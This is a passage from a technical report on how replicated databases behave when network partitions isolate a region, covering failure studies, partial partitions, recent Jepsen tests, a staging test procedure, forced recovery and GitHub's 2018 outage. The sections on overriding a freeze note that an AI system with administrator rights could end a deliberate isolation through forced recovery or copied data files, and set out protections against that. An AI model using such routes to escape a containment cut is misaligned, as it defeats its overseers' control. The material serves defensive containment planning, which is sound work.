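Every forecast so far assumes that databases follow their quorum rules when the links go down, but real databases have often broken these rules. Some kept accepting writes on the smaller side of a cut, and others stayed damaged after the links came back. A planner who counts on a freeze should first test whether it happens with the software and settings that the service uses.

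### A study of 136 failures

In *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems*, Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues (2018) examined 136 failures caused by partitions in 25 widely used systems, including MongoDB, ZooKeeper, Kafka and RabbitMQ. They took 88 from public bug trackers and 16 from reports by Jepsen, a company that tests databases, and found the other 32 with their own testing tool. From the trackers, they used only tickets from 2011 onwards that developers had not marked as minor. They also excluded failures that a crashed machine could have caused. Each failure therefore needs running machines on both sides of the partition, which is what a deliberate cut would leave.

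The study counts 80% of the failures as catastrophic, meaning that the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees. The most common result was data loss, at 27%. Nine in ten failures gave the user no error or warning. Isolating a single machine could trigger 88% of the failures, and 21% left damage that remained after the partition ended. In RabbitMQ, for example, a new machine that couldn't reach the others treated them as dead and formed its own cluster. The two clusters stayed separate after the network recovered.

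Turning users away from a region before isolating it may not prevent such failures. During the partition, 64% of them needed client requests on only one side or none at all, because databases also copy and move data on their own.

A brake fails worst when the isolated side keeps working. Ignite, an in-memory data store, offers a semaphore, a counter that limits how many programs may use something at once. When a partition isolated one replica, the machines on each side removed the ones they couldn't reach from the group and kept using the counter. A program on the isolated side would have received no sign of the partition. Raft prevents this because a minority can't vote to shrink its own group.

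Alquraan and colleagues found the Ignite failures with NEAT, their testing tool. One machine runs the test and sets the order of all requests, three run the system, and two act as clients. NEAT blocks traffic by changing the rules in a network switch or in each machine's firewall. The tests averaged 30 lines of code and used simple requests, and the researchers chose each system's most reliable settings. They still found 32 failures across seven systems, 30 of them catastrophic, although 24 were in two products, Ignite and Terracotta. Five machines were enough to reproduce every failure in the study, and three were enough for 83%, so a planner doesn't need a large installation to look for such failures.

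### Flaws in choosing leaders and changing members

Leader election played a part in 40% of the failures, more than any other mechanism, although 15 of the 25 systems choose their leaders by majority vote. The study's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Flaw in choosing a leader | Failures |
|---|---|
| The old leader overlaps with the new one | 31 |
| The winner lacks recent writes | 11 |
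| A voter backs two candidates | 10 |
| The rules for picking a winner conflict | 2 |

Raft also allows two leaders for a while, which does no harm as long as only one can commit writes and the other doesn't answer reads that must be up to date. In MongoDB, VoltDB and the Raft-based RethinkDB, the isolated leader couldn't commit writes but still answered reads from its own copy of the data. Some of those answers were out of date, and some included writes that never succeeded.

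The second flaw comes from simple rules for choosing a leader. VoltDB preferred the replica with the longest log, MongoDB the one with the latest timestamp, and Elasticsearch, a search engine, the one with the lowest identification number. Suppose the smaller side stores ten writes that it can't commit during a cut, while the larger side commits three. When the links return, a longest-log rule picks a leader from the smaller side, and that leader erases the three committed writes. Raft avoids this by comparing the term of the last entry before comparing log length.

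Elasticsearch also let a server vote for two candidates. In one of the NEAT tests, the primary server and a second server lost contact with each other, while a third could still reach both. The third voted for the second server anyway, so both the second server and the primary accepted writes. After the links returned, the lower-numbered server remained primary, and every write the other had confirmed was lost. In the earlier example of voters that lie, an intruder's machine cast the same double vote, but here the software's own design caused it.

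Changes to a group's membership played a part in another 20% of the failures. RethinkDB made a seemingly small change to Raft that caused a replica to delete its log when an administrator removed it from the group. Suppose a group has five replicas, and A and B lose contact with D and E while C can still reach all four. An administrator then tells D to shrink the group to D and E. C leaves the group and deletes its log, including the record of its own removal. A and B never receive the change, so they keep contacting C, which responds as if it were still a member. A, B and C form a majority of the old group, and D and E form a majority of the new one, so both sides accept writes to the same data.

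### What a collection of failures can't show

The 80% is a share of failures that someone noticed, reported and rated as important. It doesn't measure the chance that a database will fail in the next partition. When a database freezes correctly and recovers, nobody files a ticket, so the sample contains no correct freezes.

The number of partitions could be very large. Alquraan and colleagues cite measurements showing that partitions can occur as often as once a week. An operator with such a network would have seen about 360 of them in the seven years the tickets cover, and thousands of operators ran these systems. The number of failures is also uncertain, because most were silent and many must have gone unreported. In *The network is reliable*, aphyr and Bailis also note that organisations rarely share specifics and that many applications degrade without anyone noticing. Neither number is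 known well enough to calculate a failure rate per partition.

The study left out minor tickets, which raises the share of failures counted as catastrophic. Its 25 systems don't include etcd, CockroachDB or Spanner, which earlier examples relied on, and Elasticsearch, MongoDB and Ignite supply 56 of the 136 failures. The study is good evidence that failures of this kind are easy to trigger where the flaw exists, and testers can use it to decide where to look.

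### Partial partitions

A partial partition cuts two groups of machines off from each other while a third group can still reach both. Someone trying to isolate a region can easily cause one by missing a link. If the bank's planner blocks traffic between Ireland and Virginia but forgets the link between Ireland and Oregon, the replica in Oregon can still reach both. Counting the voters in each group no longer works, because the network hasn't split into separate groups.

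Partial partitions caused 29% of the failures in the 2018 study. Many of the same researchers then studied this fault alone in *Partial Network Partitioning* (Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues, 2022). They collected 54 such failures from 13 systems, and 42 were catastrophic. Cutting one machine off from some of the others could trigger any of these failures.

A MongoDB cluster with a witness repeatedly stopped serving requests during a network fault, even though enough voters remained connected to form a majority. Two replicas, A and B, held the data, and the witness was a third voter that broke ties. When A and B lost contact with each other, B called an election and won it with the witness's help, and the witness told A to step down. A then missed three heartbeats from B, called another election and won. The two kept replacing each other until the network recovered, and MongoDB served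 no requests during each election.

The Cloudflare outage mentioned earlier, on 2 November 2020, had a similar cause. In *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, Lianza and Snook traced it to a network switch that partly failed for six minutes. Cloudflare ran etcd on three machines. Machine 1 could no longer reach machine 3, the leader, but machine 2 could reach both. Machine 1 kept calling elections and voting for itself, machine 2 kept voting for machine 3, and etcd accepted no writes until the switch recovered.

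Etcd was frozen for about five minutes, but Cloudflare's customers had trouble for six hours and 33 minutes. The software that managed Cloudflare's databases relied on etcd to track them, and during the freeze two database clusters couldn't record that their primaries were healthy. Within two minutes of the switch fault, the software had promoted replicas in their place. Because of a defect, each promotion forced a rebuild of all the other replicas. One of the clusters checked logins, and its new primary couldn't carry the load alone. At the worst moments only 75% of requests to Cloudflare's API succeeded, and its dashboard ran up to 80 times slower than normal. A planner who cuts a link and restores it minutes later might cause an outage just as long.

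Despite the title, no machine in the incident sent false information. Lianza and Snook added a postscript accepting that machines had merely failed to receive messages, which ordinary protocols can handle. One remedy is the trial vote that FlexiRaft also uses. The third machine still heard from the leader and would have refused the cut-off follower, so the follower would never have raised the term number. *Live SMR in partitionable networks* (2022) also identifies this change as helping against machines that repeatedly call elections during a partial partition.

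Researchers disagree about whether the basic protocols survive such faults. The 2023 paper that introduced the Omni-Paxos protocol tested older protocols in three patterns of partial connectivity and reported that each could slow down badly or stop altogether. In the pattern known as quorum loss, four of the five voters, A to D, can reach only the fifth, E, and B is the leader. B can collect only two votes, its own and E's, so it can't commit anything. A, C and D can't win an election for the same reason. Only E can reach a majority, but it still receives B's heartbeats, so it doesn't stand for election and the whole group stays frozen.

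According to its designers, Omni-Paxos recovers from partitions like this within four election timeouts, about four seconds at etcd's default setting. They reported that MultiPaxos, the common form of Paxos with a lasting leader, could not recover from quorum loss. *Re-evaluation on MultiPaxos under partial network partition from the OmniPaxos paper* (2023) repeated the test with another version of MultiPaxos, which did recover. *MultiPaxos Made Complete* (2024) attributes the difference to the part of the software that decides when a leader has failed. If a request with a higher term number makes E ignore B's heartbeats, E soon stands for election and wins. (One caption in the paper names A as the new leader, but this must be a mistake, since A can collect only two of the five votes.) Two MultiPaxos products may therefore respond to the same partial cut in opposite ways, and a planner can't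 predict the response from the protocol's name.

Defences against partial partitions add to the uncertainty. Alkhatib and colleagues examined the defences in nine systems and found that some protect only one mechanism, while others shut down the entire cluster or pause up to half of its machines. Their own solution, Nifty, reroutes messages through machines that can still reach both sides. With Nifty, the bank's Irish replica would reach Virginia through Oregon and keep its vote. That is good for the bank, but it means that a cut that misses one link may not stop anything.

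Partial connections are also common outside the laboratory. *Understanding Partial Reachability in the Internet Core* (Baltra, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial disputes can leave parts of the internet unable to reach each other for days or years.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Developers had fixed 79% of the failures from the issue trackers by the time the 2018 study appeared. Nearly half of all the tickets needed a redesign, and those redesigns took 205 days on average. The versions that failed are long out of date, so their failures are weak evidence of whether today's software stops. Jepsen's analyses are a better guide. Kyle Kingsbury, who runs Jepsen, starts a real cluster, sends it random requests, injects faults and checks the recorded answers against the vendor's promises.

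Kingsbury (2025), in *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, tested versions 0.16.11 to 0.16.30 of TigerBeetle, a database for financial transfers, in work funded by its maker. The faults included complete and partial partitions, crashes, paused programs, damaged disks and clocks that jumped by up to hundreds of seconds. From version 0.16.26 onwards, TigerBeetle passed, behaving throughout as if a single machine had handled requests one at a time. But in one run with three machines, killing one raised the time per request from at most 50 milliseconds to roughly 100 seconds, until Kingsbury restarted that machine almost 1,000 seconds later. Someone who waited only ten seconds for each answer would have thought the database had stopped. Version 0.16.43 includes changes that should greatly reduce the delay.

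In December 2025 Jepsen published an analysis of version 2.12.1 of NATS, which passes messages between programs, and reported that corrupted files or simulated machine failures could make it lose data or leave it in a lasting split-brain (Jepsen, 2026). By default, NATS confirmed new messages before writing them to disk, which it did only every two minutes, so a single power failure combined with a partition could erase confirmed messages. Replying for Synadia, the company behind NATS, Twigg (2025) wrote that Synadia had already fixed one of the faults, which deleted data after crashes in older versions.

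MariaDB Galera Cluster, the system with adjustable vote weights, did worse. Kingsbury (2026), in *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, tested versions 12.1.2 to 12.2.2 on three machines. When crashes and partitions occurred together, the cluster lost confirmed writes once every few hours of testing. In one run, about 19 seconds of writes to four rows vanished. MariaDB rated the fault critical, and the ticket for it was still open in June 2026. Galera also returned old data every few minutes, even without any failures.

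None of the three analyses reports lost writes from a partition alone, whereas in 2018 a partition alone was enough to cause one failure in eight. This is encouraging if the regions are cut off only briefly. During a long partition, some machines will crash and operators will restart others, which produces the combinations of events that broke NATS and Galera.

The recent tests also don't cover most of the systems a planner would ask about. According to Jepsen's list of analyses up to March 2026, etcd was last tested in January 2020, MongoDB in May 2020, CockroachDB in 2017 and ZooKeeper in 2013. Spanner, DynamoDB and Aurora DSQL aren't on the list. In autumn 2026 Jepsen reported 96 issues in ParticleDB, a new database built partly by AI, but the summary doesn't describe how the database behaves in a partition.

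A clean result also has limits. Jepsen warns that its tests can find errors but can't prove there are none, and in October 2026 it fixed a serious bug in its own checking software.

### A test for a staging copy

Engineers run trials on a staging copy, a second installation of the service that customers never use. For a useful test, it needs the same software versions, settings, client programs and voter layout as the real service. The client programs matter because they can contain faults too. In 2024, Jepsen traced lost updates in its etcd tests to jetcd, a library that Java programs use to reach etcd.

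The test itself needs one client program on each side of the planned cut.

1. Run both clients for an hour without a cut. If old data or missing writes turn up now, as they would in Galera, the cut isn't the cause.
2. Have each client add numbered entries to a shared list, ten a second, and save each result on its own disk as accepted, refused or unanswered. Set a time limit after which an entry counts as unanswered. Each client also reads the list regularly.
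3. Block all traffic between the two sides, in both directions, and note the time on each side.
4. Note the last entry that each side accepted and the last up-to-date read that the isolated side returned.
5. Restore the links, let the clients run for another minute, and wait until the replicas match.
6. Read the full list from every replica and compare it with the two records.

The test writes ten entries a second because some failures occur only if a write arrives before the old leader steps down. Alquraan and colleagues found such failures in RabbitMQ, Redis, Hazelcast and VoltDB, for instance when a write arrived within three heartbeats. With etcd's default heartbeat of 100 milliseconds, that window would last 0.3 seconds, enough for three entries at this rate. A test that wrote one entry a second would usually miss it.

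The time limit matters for databases like TigerBeetle, whose clients never report a timeout and keep retrying until they get an answer. Without a limit, the record would show a client that stopped for no stated reason. A planner should also look for entries that the isolated client first sent during the cut, because retries can cause them to succeed once the links return. This is correct behavior for the database, but if the entry is an order to start a hundred machines, the brake has only delayed it.

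In this example, the bank's database has one voter each in Ireland, Virginia and Oregon, and the leader is in Ireland. The clients run in Ireland and Virginia, and a message takes 35 milliseconds to travel between them. One minute into the test, 50 milliseconds after each client has sent entry 600, the planner isolates Ireland for ten minutes. Neither client retries. Virginia becomes leader 2.5 seconds after the isolation begins.

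| Entries | Client's record | In the final list? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland 1–599 | Accepted | Yes | Pass |
| Ireland 600 | No answer | Yes | Pass: the result was unknown |
| Ireland 601–6,600 | Refused or no answer | No | Pass: the isolated side stopped |
| Virginia 1–599 | Accepted | Yes | Pass |
| Virginia 600 | No answer | No | Pass: the result was unknown |
| Virginia 601–625 | Refused or no answer | No | Pass: a pause of 2.5 seconds |
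| Virginia 626–6,600 | Accepted | Yes | Pass: the larger side carried on |

The two entries numbered 600 ended differently because of a 15-millisecond difference in timing. Ireland's entry went straight to the leader and reached Virginia just before the cut, so two of the three voters held it and the new leader kept it. Virginia's entry had to travel to the leader first, and no copy got back to Virginia before the cut. Either result is acceptable when the client has not yet received an answer.

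Suppose instead that the record shows Ireland's entries 601 to 603 as accepted. The isolated side took writes for 0.3 seconds after the cut, so the test has failed, even if that side then stopped for good. If those three entries are missing from the final list, the database also lost data it had confirmed. On either side, the test also fails if an accepted entry is missing, a definitely refused entry is present, or an entry appears twice without a retry. Elasticsearch once had the second of these failures, reporting a write as failed after the primary had completed it.

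Before the test, a planner should also write down which side is supposed to carry on. If Virginia never resumes, the data may be safe, but the cut has stopped more than intended. If Ireland still refuses entries an hour after the links return, the cut has done lasting damage.

### How many runs are enough

A single clean run is weak evidence that the software stops as designed. If a fault like Galera's appears on average once in three hours of testing, a ten-minute run has about a 5% chance of catching it, and raising the chance to 95% takes about nine hours. The number of cuts also matters. A database that mishandled one cut in ten would get through 30 cuts without an error about 4% of the time. So 30 clean cuts suggest a failure rate below roughly 10%, which may not be low enough for a brake that someone uses only once.

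Testers should therefore vary the runs instead of repeating the easiest one. They can isolate the leader's region in some runs and a follower's in others. They can block only the link between Ireland and Virginia, or, in other runs, only one direction of it. They can also crash a machine during the cut, or start moving a voter just before it. At least one run should last longer than every automatic response in the system, which for Spanner's dual-region configuration means more than 45 minutes.

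Engineers can do much of this with free tools. Jepsen publishes its software, which since December 2025 has been able to plot requests over time in different colours, so that testers can see whether only reads succeeded during a partition. The University of Waterloo group presented Slicify, another tool for testing partitions, in 2024. ArcadeDB, a database maker, used Jepsen's software for 34 test runs on five machines, with faults including partitions, crashes, pauses and clock errors. It stresses that Jepsen neither ran nor reviewed these tests, and planners should be cautious about any vendor's own results.

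A staging copy has few users and connects to few other systems, so Cloudflare's long outage, which came from the load on a login database, might never have appeared in one. Only a test on the live service would find such dependencies.

Google already runs planned outages of Chubby, its lock service. The global version of Chubby, which has replicas in different regions, failed so rarely that other teams began to build services that couldn't work without it. According to Google's handbook for its reliability engineers, the company therefore takes global Chubby down in any quarter in which real failures haven't already used up its allowance of downtime. Services that depend on it too heavily then break soon after they are built, at a time when the engineers are ready. A planned outage stops the whole lock service, so it doesn't show what an isolated minority of replicas would do, but it does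 show which programs would stop if Chubby did.

Customers of Spanner, DynamoDB and other hosted databases can't reach the links between the voters, so the provider would have to run the test. A government that wanted to rely on the freeze would have to ask for the results beforehand.

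## Keeping the isolated side from starting to write again

A database that stops correctly when the links go down may start writing again before they come back. Some products shrink the group until the remaining voters make up a majority, some tools promote a standby copy without a vote, and vendors commonly let administrators resume without a quorum. Other features keep the isolated side frozen.

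### Fencing off an old leader

Ongaro and Ousterhout specify that a voter rejects any request with a term older than its own, so term numbers already fence off a displaced leader inside a Raft group.

Programs outside the group need a similar fence. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes a program that locks a file and then pauses for a long time to clear out its memory. The lock expires during the pause and another program takes it. When the first program resumes, it finishes its write and may corrupt the file. Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between machines, prevents this by giving each new lock holder a higher number, called a fencing token, which the holder attaches to every write. Once the file store has received token 2, it refuses writes that carry token 1.

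Suppose the bank's nightly transfer program runs in Ireland and holds token 7 when a cut isolates the region. A copy in Virginia takes over with token 8 and writes to a file store in Oregon. If the Irish program later reaches the Oregon store, the store rejects its writes. A file store in Ireland, however, has never received token 8, so it may accept token 7 for as long as the cut lasts. Fencing protects the data that the larger side can reach, but work inside the isolated region can continue.

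### Membership rules and automatic shutdown

According to etcd's *Runtime reconfiguration*, a membership change needs a majority, as a write does, so two isolated voters in a group of five can't remove the other three. MongoDB lets an ordinary change add or remove only one voting member at a time.

The developers of etcd considered letting operators force out failed members but decided against it. According to etcd's *Design of runtime reconfiguration*, a forced removal would skip the vote, and if the removed member were still alive, two diverging groups could end up with the same identity. This risk applies to a deliberate cut because the missing members are still alive.

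Some products go further and shut down the side that loses quorum. Vertica's *Quorum* compares two modes of Vertica, a database for analysing large datasets. A database without a quorum shuts down in Enterprise Mode but becomes read-only in Eon Mode, where users can usually still run queries. Shutdown is the better brake because it also ends the stale reads that a program might otherwise rely on during the cut.

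Apache Geode, which keeps data in memory across many machines, also shuts down the losing side by default. According to Geode's *How Network Partitioning Management Works*, the coordinating machine announces the shutdown to all members, and a member that misses the message has to detect the loss itself. A cut between regions would probably block the announcement, so the freeze depends on the isolated machines detecting the loss on their own.

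### Why a slow cut may fail

A group that still has a quorum can remove the voters it has lost, and each removal may lower the number of votes it needs. Suppose a group has five voters, A to E, with A as leader. A and B are in the region the planner wants to isolate, and C, D and E are each in their own region.

If the planner cuts all the links at once, A and B have two of five votes and freeze. Suppose instead that the planner cuts A and B off from one region at a time, an hour apart, and the group removes each lost voter before the next cut.

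| Event | Members | Votes needed | Voters still in contact with A, including A | Can A commit writes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden cut: C, D and E lost together | 5 | 3 | A, B | No |
| Gradual cut: E lost | 5 | 3 | A, B, C, D | Yes |
| The group removes E | 4 | 3 | A, B, C, D | Yes |
| D lost | 4 | 3 | A, B, C | Yes |
| The group removes D | 3 | 2 | A, B, C | Yes |
| C lost | 3 | 2 | A, B | Yes |

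Both cuts end with the same links down, but after the gradual one the isolated region still has a working database.

The three voters outside can't take over, even if they can all reach each other. C belongs to a group of three and needs a vote from A or B. D's last known group has four members, and C is the only other one D can reach. E missed the removals and still counts five members, so it could win with votes from C and D, but they refuse because their logs are more up to date. The gradual cut has therefore stopped writes for the users it was supposed to spare.

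The planner doesn't have to cut everything at once. If E goes first and C and D follow together an hour later, the group has shrunk to four members by then and needs three votes, so A and B freeze. The last step has to remove enough voters to break the quorum before the group can adjust.

Some products make these adjustments automatically. HashiCorp's *Consul Autopilot* explains that Consul, a coordination service, removes dead servers by default, so they stop counting towards the quorum. With this feature off, Consul keeps a dead server on its list for 72 hours, which would be long enough for most gradual cuts. A minimum group size would also help. To freeze r voters, the group must never shrink below 2r members, because 2r members need r + 1 votes for a quorum. For A and B, the minimum is four members. Consul has a setting for the minimum quorum, but its default is zero.

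Windows failover clusters, in which servers take over one another's work, also adjust by default. Microsoft's *Define Windows Server failover clustering* explains that such a cluster can continue on a single machine. This works only if the servers disappear one after another. According to Microsoft's *Configure and manage quorum*, a cluster can't survive losing a majority of its voters at once.

The same feature changes the expected outcome for a group with two voters in each of two regions, the only layout in the earlier table that a single isolation could freeze everywhere. Microsoft's *Understanding cluster and pool quorum* explains that in a four-server cluster without a witness, Windows takes away one server's vote to make the total odd. If the two regions then lose contact, the side with two of the three votes keeps running. Storage Spaces Direct, Microsoft's software for pooling the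 servers' disks, counts the disks' votes separately and doesn't adjust the total, so the storage may freeze even if the servers have a quorum.

Geode declares a partition if the members that still respond hold less than 51% of the weight the cluster had just before the latest change. If a cluster of five equally weighted machines loses three at once, 40% of the weight remains and the last two machines shut down. If it loses the three one at a time, the remaining weight is 80%, then 75%, then 67% of the previous total, so the last two keep running. The coordinator waits 12 seconds for each member's reply, so a cut that takes only a few seconds probably counts as one change.

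Even if the software never removes members by itself, its operators might. During a cut that proceeds over several hours, an engineer who doesn't know its purpose might remove the missing etcd voters by hand, following the standard advice for dead machines.

### Settings and tools that skip the vote

Some databases let the customer choose how many replicas must confirm a write. In Oracle's NoSQL database, the weakest setting requires none. Oracle's *Master is in the Minority Node Partition* describes a network cut that leaves the master, Oracle's term for the leader, on the smaller side. With this setting, the master keeps accepting writes while the larger side elects another master. When the links return, the database keeps the larger side's writes and discards the rest. Oracle strongly recommends against the setting for anyone who cares about the data, but a runaway program that needs a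 working database for only a day might use it anyway.

According to Hazelcast's *Split-Brain Syndrome*, customers of the company's in-memory store can set a minimum size below which a group rejects requests. Without that minimum, both sides can keep working and merge their data afterwards.

Automatic promotion is risky when a tool outside the database promotes a standby as soon as the primary goes silent, because the tool can't distinguish a dead machine from a cut cable. GitHub's paired file servers had this problem. Promotion that depends on votes is safer. For automatic failover between two sites, Microsoft recommends equal votes at each site and a witness at a separate location, so only the side that reaches the witness can take over. For manual failover, an operator can remove the backup site's votes, and the backup then stays down until an administrator starts it.

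A tool can automate recovery from quorum loss. *Recovering a cluster that has lost quorum* describes a controller for the search engine Typesense that regularly checks the status of every node. If it finds no leader, it immediately reduces the cluster to one node, which forms a majority by itself, and then adds the others back. On the isolated side of a cut, the controller could let writes resume before anyone had decided to allow them. It runs on Kubernetes, though, so it probably couldn't resize the cluster if the Kubernetes control plane had lost its own quorum.

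### Forced recovery

Forced recovery exists because some losses are permanent. If a fire destroys three of five voters, the other two will never have a quorum again, although they may hold nearly all the data. Microsoft gives the example of a disaster at a main site that would take a long time to repair, where an operator would probably want to force the backup site online. MongoDB's *Reconfigure Self-Managed Replica Set for Unavailable Members* also covers voters that are merely unreachable, as in a geographically distributed group where no local set of members can reach a majority. A regional cut can cause this.

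The procedures differ, but in each of them an administrator declares one or more surviving replicas to be the whole group, which gives them a majority. OKD, a platform built on Kubernetes, can rebuild etcd from the data on one surviving machine without a backup, and Kubernetes then accepts changes again.

Forcing the isolated side to accept writes again gives up the overlap between quorums, on which every guarantee depends. In a group of five voters, C, D and E may have stored and committed a write that never reached A or B. If an administrator rebuilds the group from A and B, the new group loses that write, even though the client received a confirmation. MongoDB warns that forced changes can undo writes that a majority had accepted.

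Committed data is certain to survive only if the lost voters are too few to form a write quorum. Confluent's *Disaster Recovery for Multi-Region KRaft Clusters* applies this to Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs. With six voters split evenly between two regions, a write needs four votes, so losing one region can't destroy a committed write, but it stops the group from committing new ones. The survivors' logs may differ, so Confluent tells operators to rebuild from the most up-to-date one, which they find by comparing logs as Raft voters do.

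Forced recovery can also commit writes that never had a majority. HashiCorp's *Recover from an outage*, a guide for the job scheduler Nomad, warns that the procedure commits every outstanding entry in the surviving logs. In the earlier five-voter example, A and B held a withdrawal, x, that A couldn't commit. A forced recovery in their isolated region would commit x even though C, D and E had already committed a different withdrawal, y, so the bank would have paid out twice.

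The vendors try to prevent this by requiring that the missing voters stay offline. HashiCorp tells operators to confirm that the servers they leave out have failed and won't return. Confluent wants the failed region kept offline until the rebuild is complete, because its voters might otherwise form a competing quorum. After a deliberate cut, however, the excluded voters are healthy and may be serving customers. If the cut falls between Confluent's two regions, each has three of the six voters and neither can write. If administrators in both regions then run the recovery, they create two working groups with different histories.

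The freeze could end quickly once someone decides to end it. By default, Confluent's tool allows 5 minutes to compare the surviving logs and 15 minutes to rebuild the group.

### Whoever controls the machines can end the freeze

One person may be able to end a freeze. EDB's *pgd raft restore v6.5.0* documents the recovery command for a distributed version of PostgreSQL. The command requires a single administrative role, doesn't ask for confirmation, and removes nodes irreversibly, though the operator can preview the plan. Recovering a Nomad cluster requires access to the data folder on the remaining servers. Microsoft's *Force a WSFC Cluster to Start Without a Quorum* requires an account with administrator rights on every machine in the cluster. After a forced start, the cluster ignores its vote settings until it regains enough votes, and according to Microsoft the administrator is in full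 control.

By default, quorum loss stops software that follows the protocol from writing, but an administrator who controls the machines on the isolated side can override this. An AI system with administrator rights could do the same.

Removing the recovery commands from the software wouldn't keep the isolated side from writing again. etcd's *Disaster recovery* explains that an operator can start a new etcd group, with a new list of members, from one copy of the data. The new group gets a new identity so that its members can't join the old one by accident. Anyone who can copy a replica's files can build a database that accepts writes and isn't bound by the original database's rules.

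The freeze is harder to override in hosted databases such as Spanner or DynamoDB because customers don't administer the machines that hold the voters. A forced recovery would normally need the provider, although customers can switch Spanner's dual-region configuration to one region themselves. An inventory of services should therefore record where the voters are and who administers them in each region.

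### Protections against an override

The most direct protection is to keep recovery rights outside the region. An administrator would need a credential from another region to use the recovery tools, and after the cut nobody inside could obtain a new one. Credentials issued before the cut would still work until they expired. Someone who logged in just before the cut would have time for Confluent's 20 minutes if credentials lasted an hour, but might not if they lasted ten minutes. Because cloud regions check permissions on their own to survive a disconnection, a customer would have to set up this dependence on purpose.

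The dependence becomes a problem if a flood destroys the regions outside, because the surviving region then needs forced recovery and can't get permission for it. Storing a second set of rights in a third region reduces this risk but gives a planner another region to isolate.

An operator can also require several people to approve a recovery. For example, it might split a recovery key among three holders in different regions, so that any two can use it together. One compromised administrator in the isolated region would have only one of the two shares needed, while honest holders could still agree by telephone. The approval requirement does not help if only the recovery tool enforces it, because someone with the data files can bypass the tool.

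Encryption can do more to keep the isolated side from writing again. If the replicas' disks are encrypted and the keys are stored elsewhere, copied files are unreadable. A running server already has its keys in memory, but the recovery procedures for Nomad and Kafka stop or restart the surviving servers, which would then have to fetch the keys again. HashiCorp tells Nomad operators to check that at least one server still has the key files before restarting, so this protection works only if those files are not kept on the servers.

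Alerts on membership changes are most useful before the cut. Someone who expects a region to be isolated can move voters into it through ordinary votes. If a group has two voters in North, two in South and one in East, adding two servers in North gives that region four of seven votes. By default, Consul lets a new server vote once it has been stable for ten seconds. A planner should check the list of members immediately before cutting the links, and ideally block changes to it once the cut is under discussion.

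Alerts from the isolated region need a separate route out, such as a satellite link, because the ordinary connection is down during the cut. Windows records event 1177 when a cluster stops for lack of a quorum, and displays a warning while a cluster is being forced to run without one. If the planner receives the event and later the warning, somebody on the isolated side has restarted the cluster. Receiving no alerts proves little, because whoever controls the machines can also switch off the alerts.

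## Reconnecting regions without losing or duplicating data

Once the links return, the two sides have to agree on one set of data. This is easy if only one side accepted writes during the cut, but it can take days if both did. A service whose voters are all in one region has nothing to reconcile, because those voters never lost contact with one another. The other classes of service each need different handling.

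### Consensus groups

In an ordinary consensus group, returning voters automatically drop the entries that never committed and copy the missing ones from the leader. RabbitMQ warns that after a long cut this can be a lot of data, and that a returning member is effectively unavailable, and can't become leader, until it has caught up. DynamoDB's strongly consistent tables behave similarly. According to AWS's *Using DynamoDB global tables*, a region that is catching up returns errors for writes and for up-to-date reads, while the other regions work normally.

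The freeze can therefore outlast the cut by hours. If a database takes 20 megabytes of writes a second and the cut lasts a day, the isolated replica misses about 1.7 terabytes. At 200 megabytes a second, of which 20 are new writes, it needs about 2 hours and 40 minutes to catch up.

Even a correct recovery can cause work to happen twice. When a RabbitMQ leader disappears, its successor redelivers every message that a program received but had not yet acknowledged. If the message was an order to pay a supplier, the program has to detect the repeat to avoid paying twice. Alquraan and colleagues describe a similar fault in MapReduce, a system for processing large datasets. A partition cut off the program in charge of a job from the manager that had assigned the job, though both could still reach the worker machines. The manager treated the program as crashed and started another, so the client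 received two results.

Catching up can also go wrong. In the ZooKeeper failures from the same study, a server that had missed many updates copied the stored data but did not update its in-memory log. If that server later became leader, it could pass on the incomplete log. In Redis, an in-memory database, a partition during a copy permanently corrupted the log on the receiving machine. These reports are from 2018 or earlier, but they are a good reason to avoid disturbing the links until the replicas match.

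### An old primary with writes that its successor lacks

In a single-writer service, the replicas copy the writes they missed and continue as before, unless somebody promoted one of them while the regions were disconnected. In that case, the old primary may have writes that the new one lacks.

When the old primary reconnects, Microsoft's SQL Server database makes it a secondary and suspends its databases. An operator has to resume each one by hand, which rolls back every write that the new primary lacks. Microsoft therefore advises anyone worried about lost data to try to take a snapshot before resuming. But the new primary can't trim its log while any database stays suspended, so its disk may fill up.

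When the old region of an Amazon Aurora global database recovers, AWS automatically tries to take a snapshot of the old storage volume and restores the region from a copy of the current primary. In Cosmos DB, a Microsoft cloud database, customers who use the NoSQL interface can find the stranded writes in a "conflict feed", a list that their own programs must process, according to Microsoft. The region returns as a read region, and the customer decides when to move writes back. If the region had been taken offline, bringing it back may take three or more business days, according to Microsoft's *Disaster recovery guidance for Azure Cosmos DB*.

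### GitHub's 43 seconds

A few stranded writes caused serious problems for GitHub in October 2018. GitHub kept issues, logins and other records in MySQL databases whose primaries were in its main data centre on the US East Coast. A tool called Orchestrator monitored the databases and promoted a replacement if a primary failed. Copies of Orchestrator ran at several sites and used Raft to agree on what to do.

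GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) reports that at 22:52 UTC, engineers replacing faulty optical equipment cut the connection between the main data centre and the company's East Coast network hub for 43 seconds. In that time, the Orchestrator nodes on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud formed a quorum and began moving the primaries to the West Coast. GitHub's applications started writing there as soon as they could reach it. But the old primaries held a few seconds of writes that had not been replicated to the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest clusters.

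Raft worked correctly during the GitHub outage. The isolated data centre lost its quorum, and the other two sites had one. But Orchestrator's Raft votes decided only which server should be primary. MySQL replicated the data separately, and a primary in the East could accept a write before any other region had stored it. According to *Analyzing the GitHub outage*, the proper design would send the database commands through Raft. The post's example, Rqlite, manages 10 to 200 operations a second, which is probably far too few for GitHub.

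A planner who listed GitHub's databases under "uses Raft" would have expected the isolated side to freeze. The inventory needs to record what the votes decide. If they decide only which server is primary, the old primary may keep serving nearby programs for as long as the cut lasts.

By the time GitHub's engineers understood the problem, the West Coast databases had accepted more than 30 minutes of writes. Returning to the East at once would have left those writes behind, so GitHub kept the West Coast's data and rebuilt the East. It knew this would make the site unusable for many people, because the applications were still in the East and couldn't work properly when most database calls had to cross the country. It also stopped sending webhooks, which automatically notify other companies' programs of changes, and stopped building the websites it hosts for users.

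| Time (UTC) | State of the recovery |
|---|---|
| 21 October, 22:52 | The connection fails for 43 seconds |
| 22 October, 00:41 | Engineers have started restoring all affected databases from backups |
| 06:51 | Several databases are back, and GitHub predicts two more hours |
| 11:12 | All primaries are in the East again, but dozens of read replicas are hours behind |
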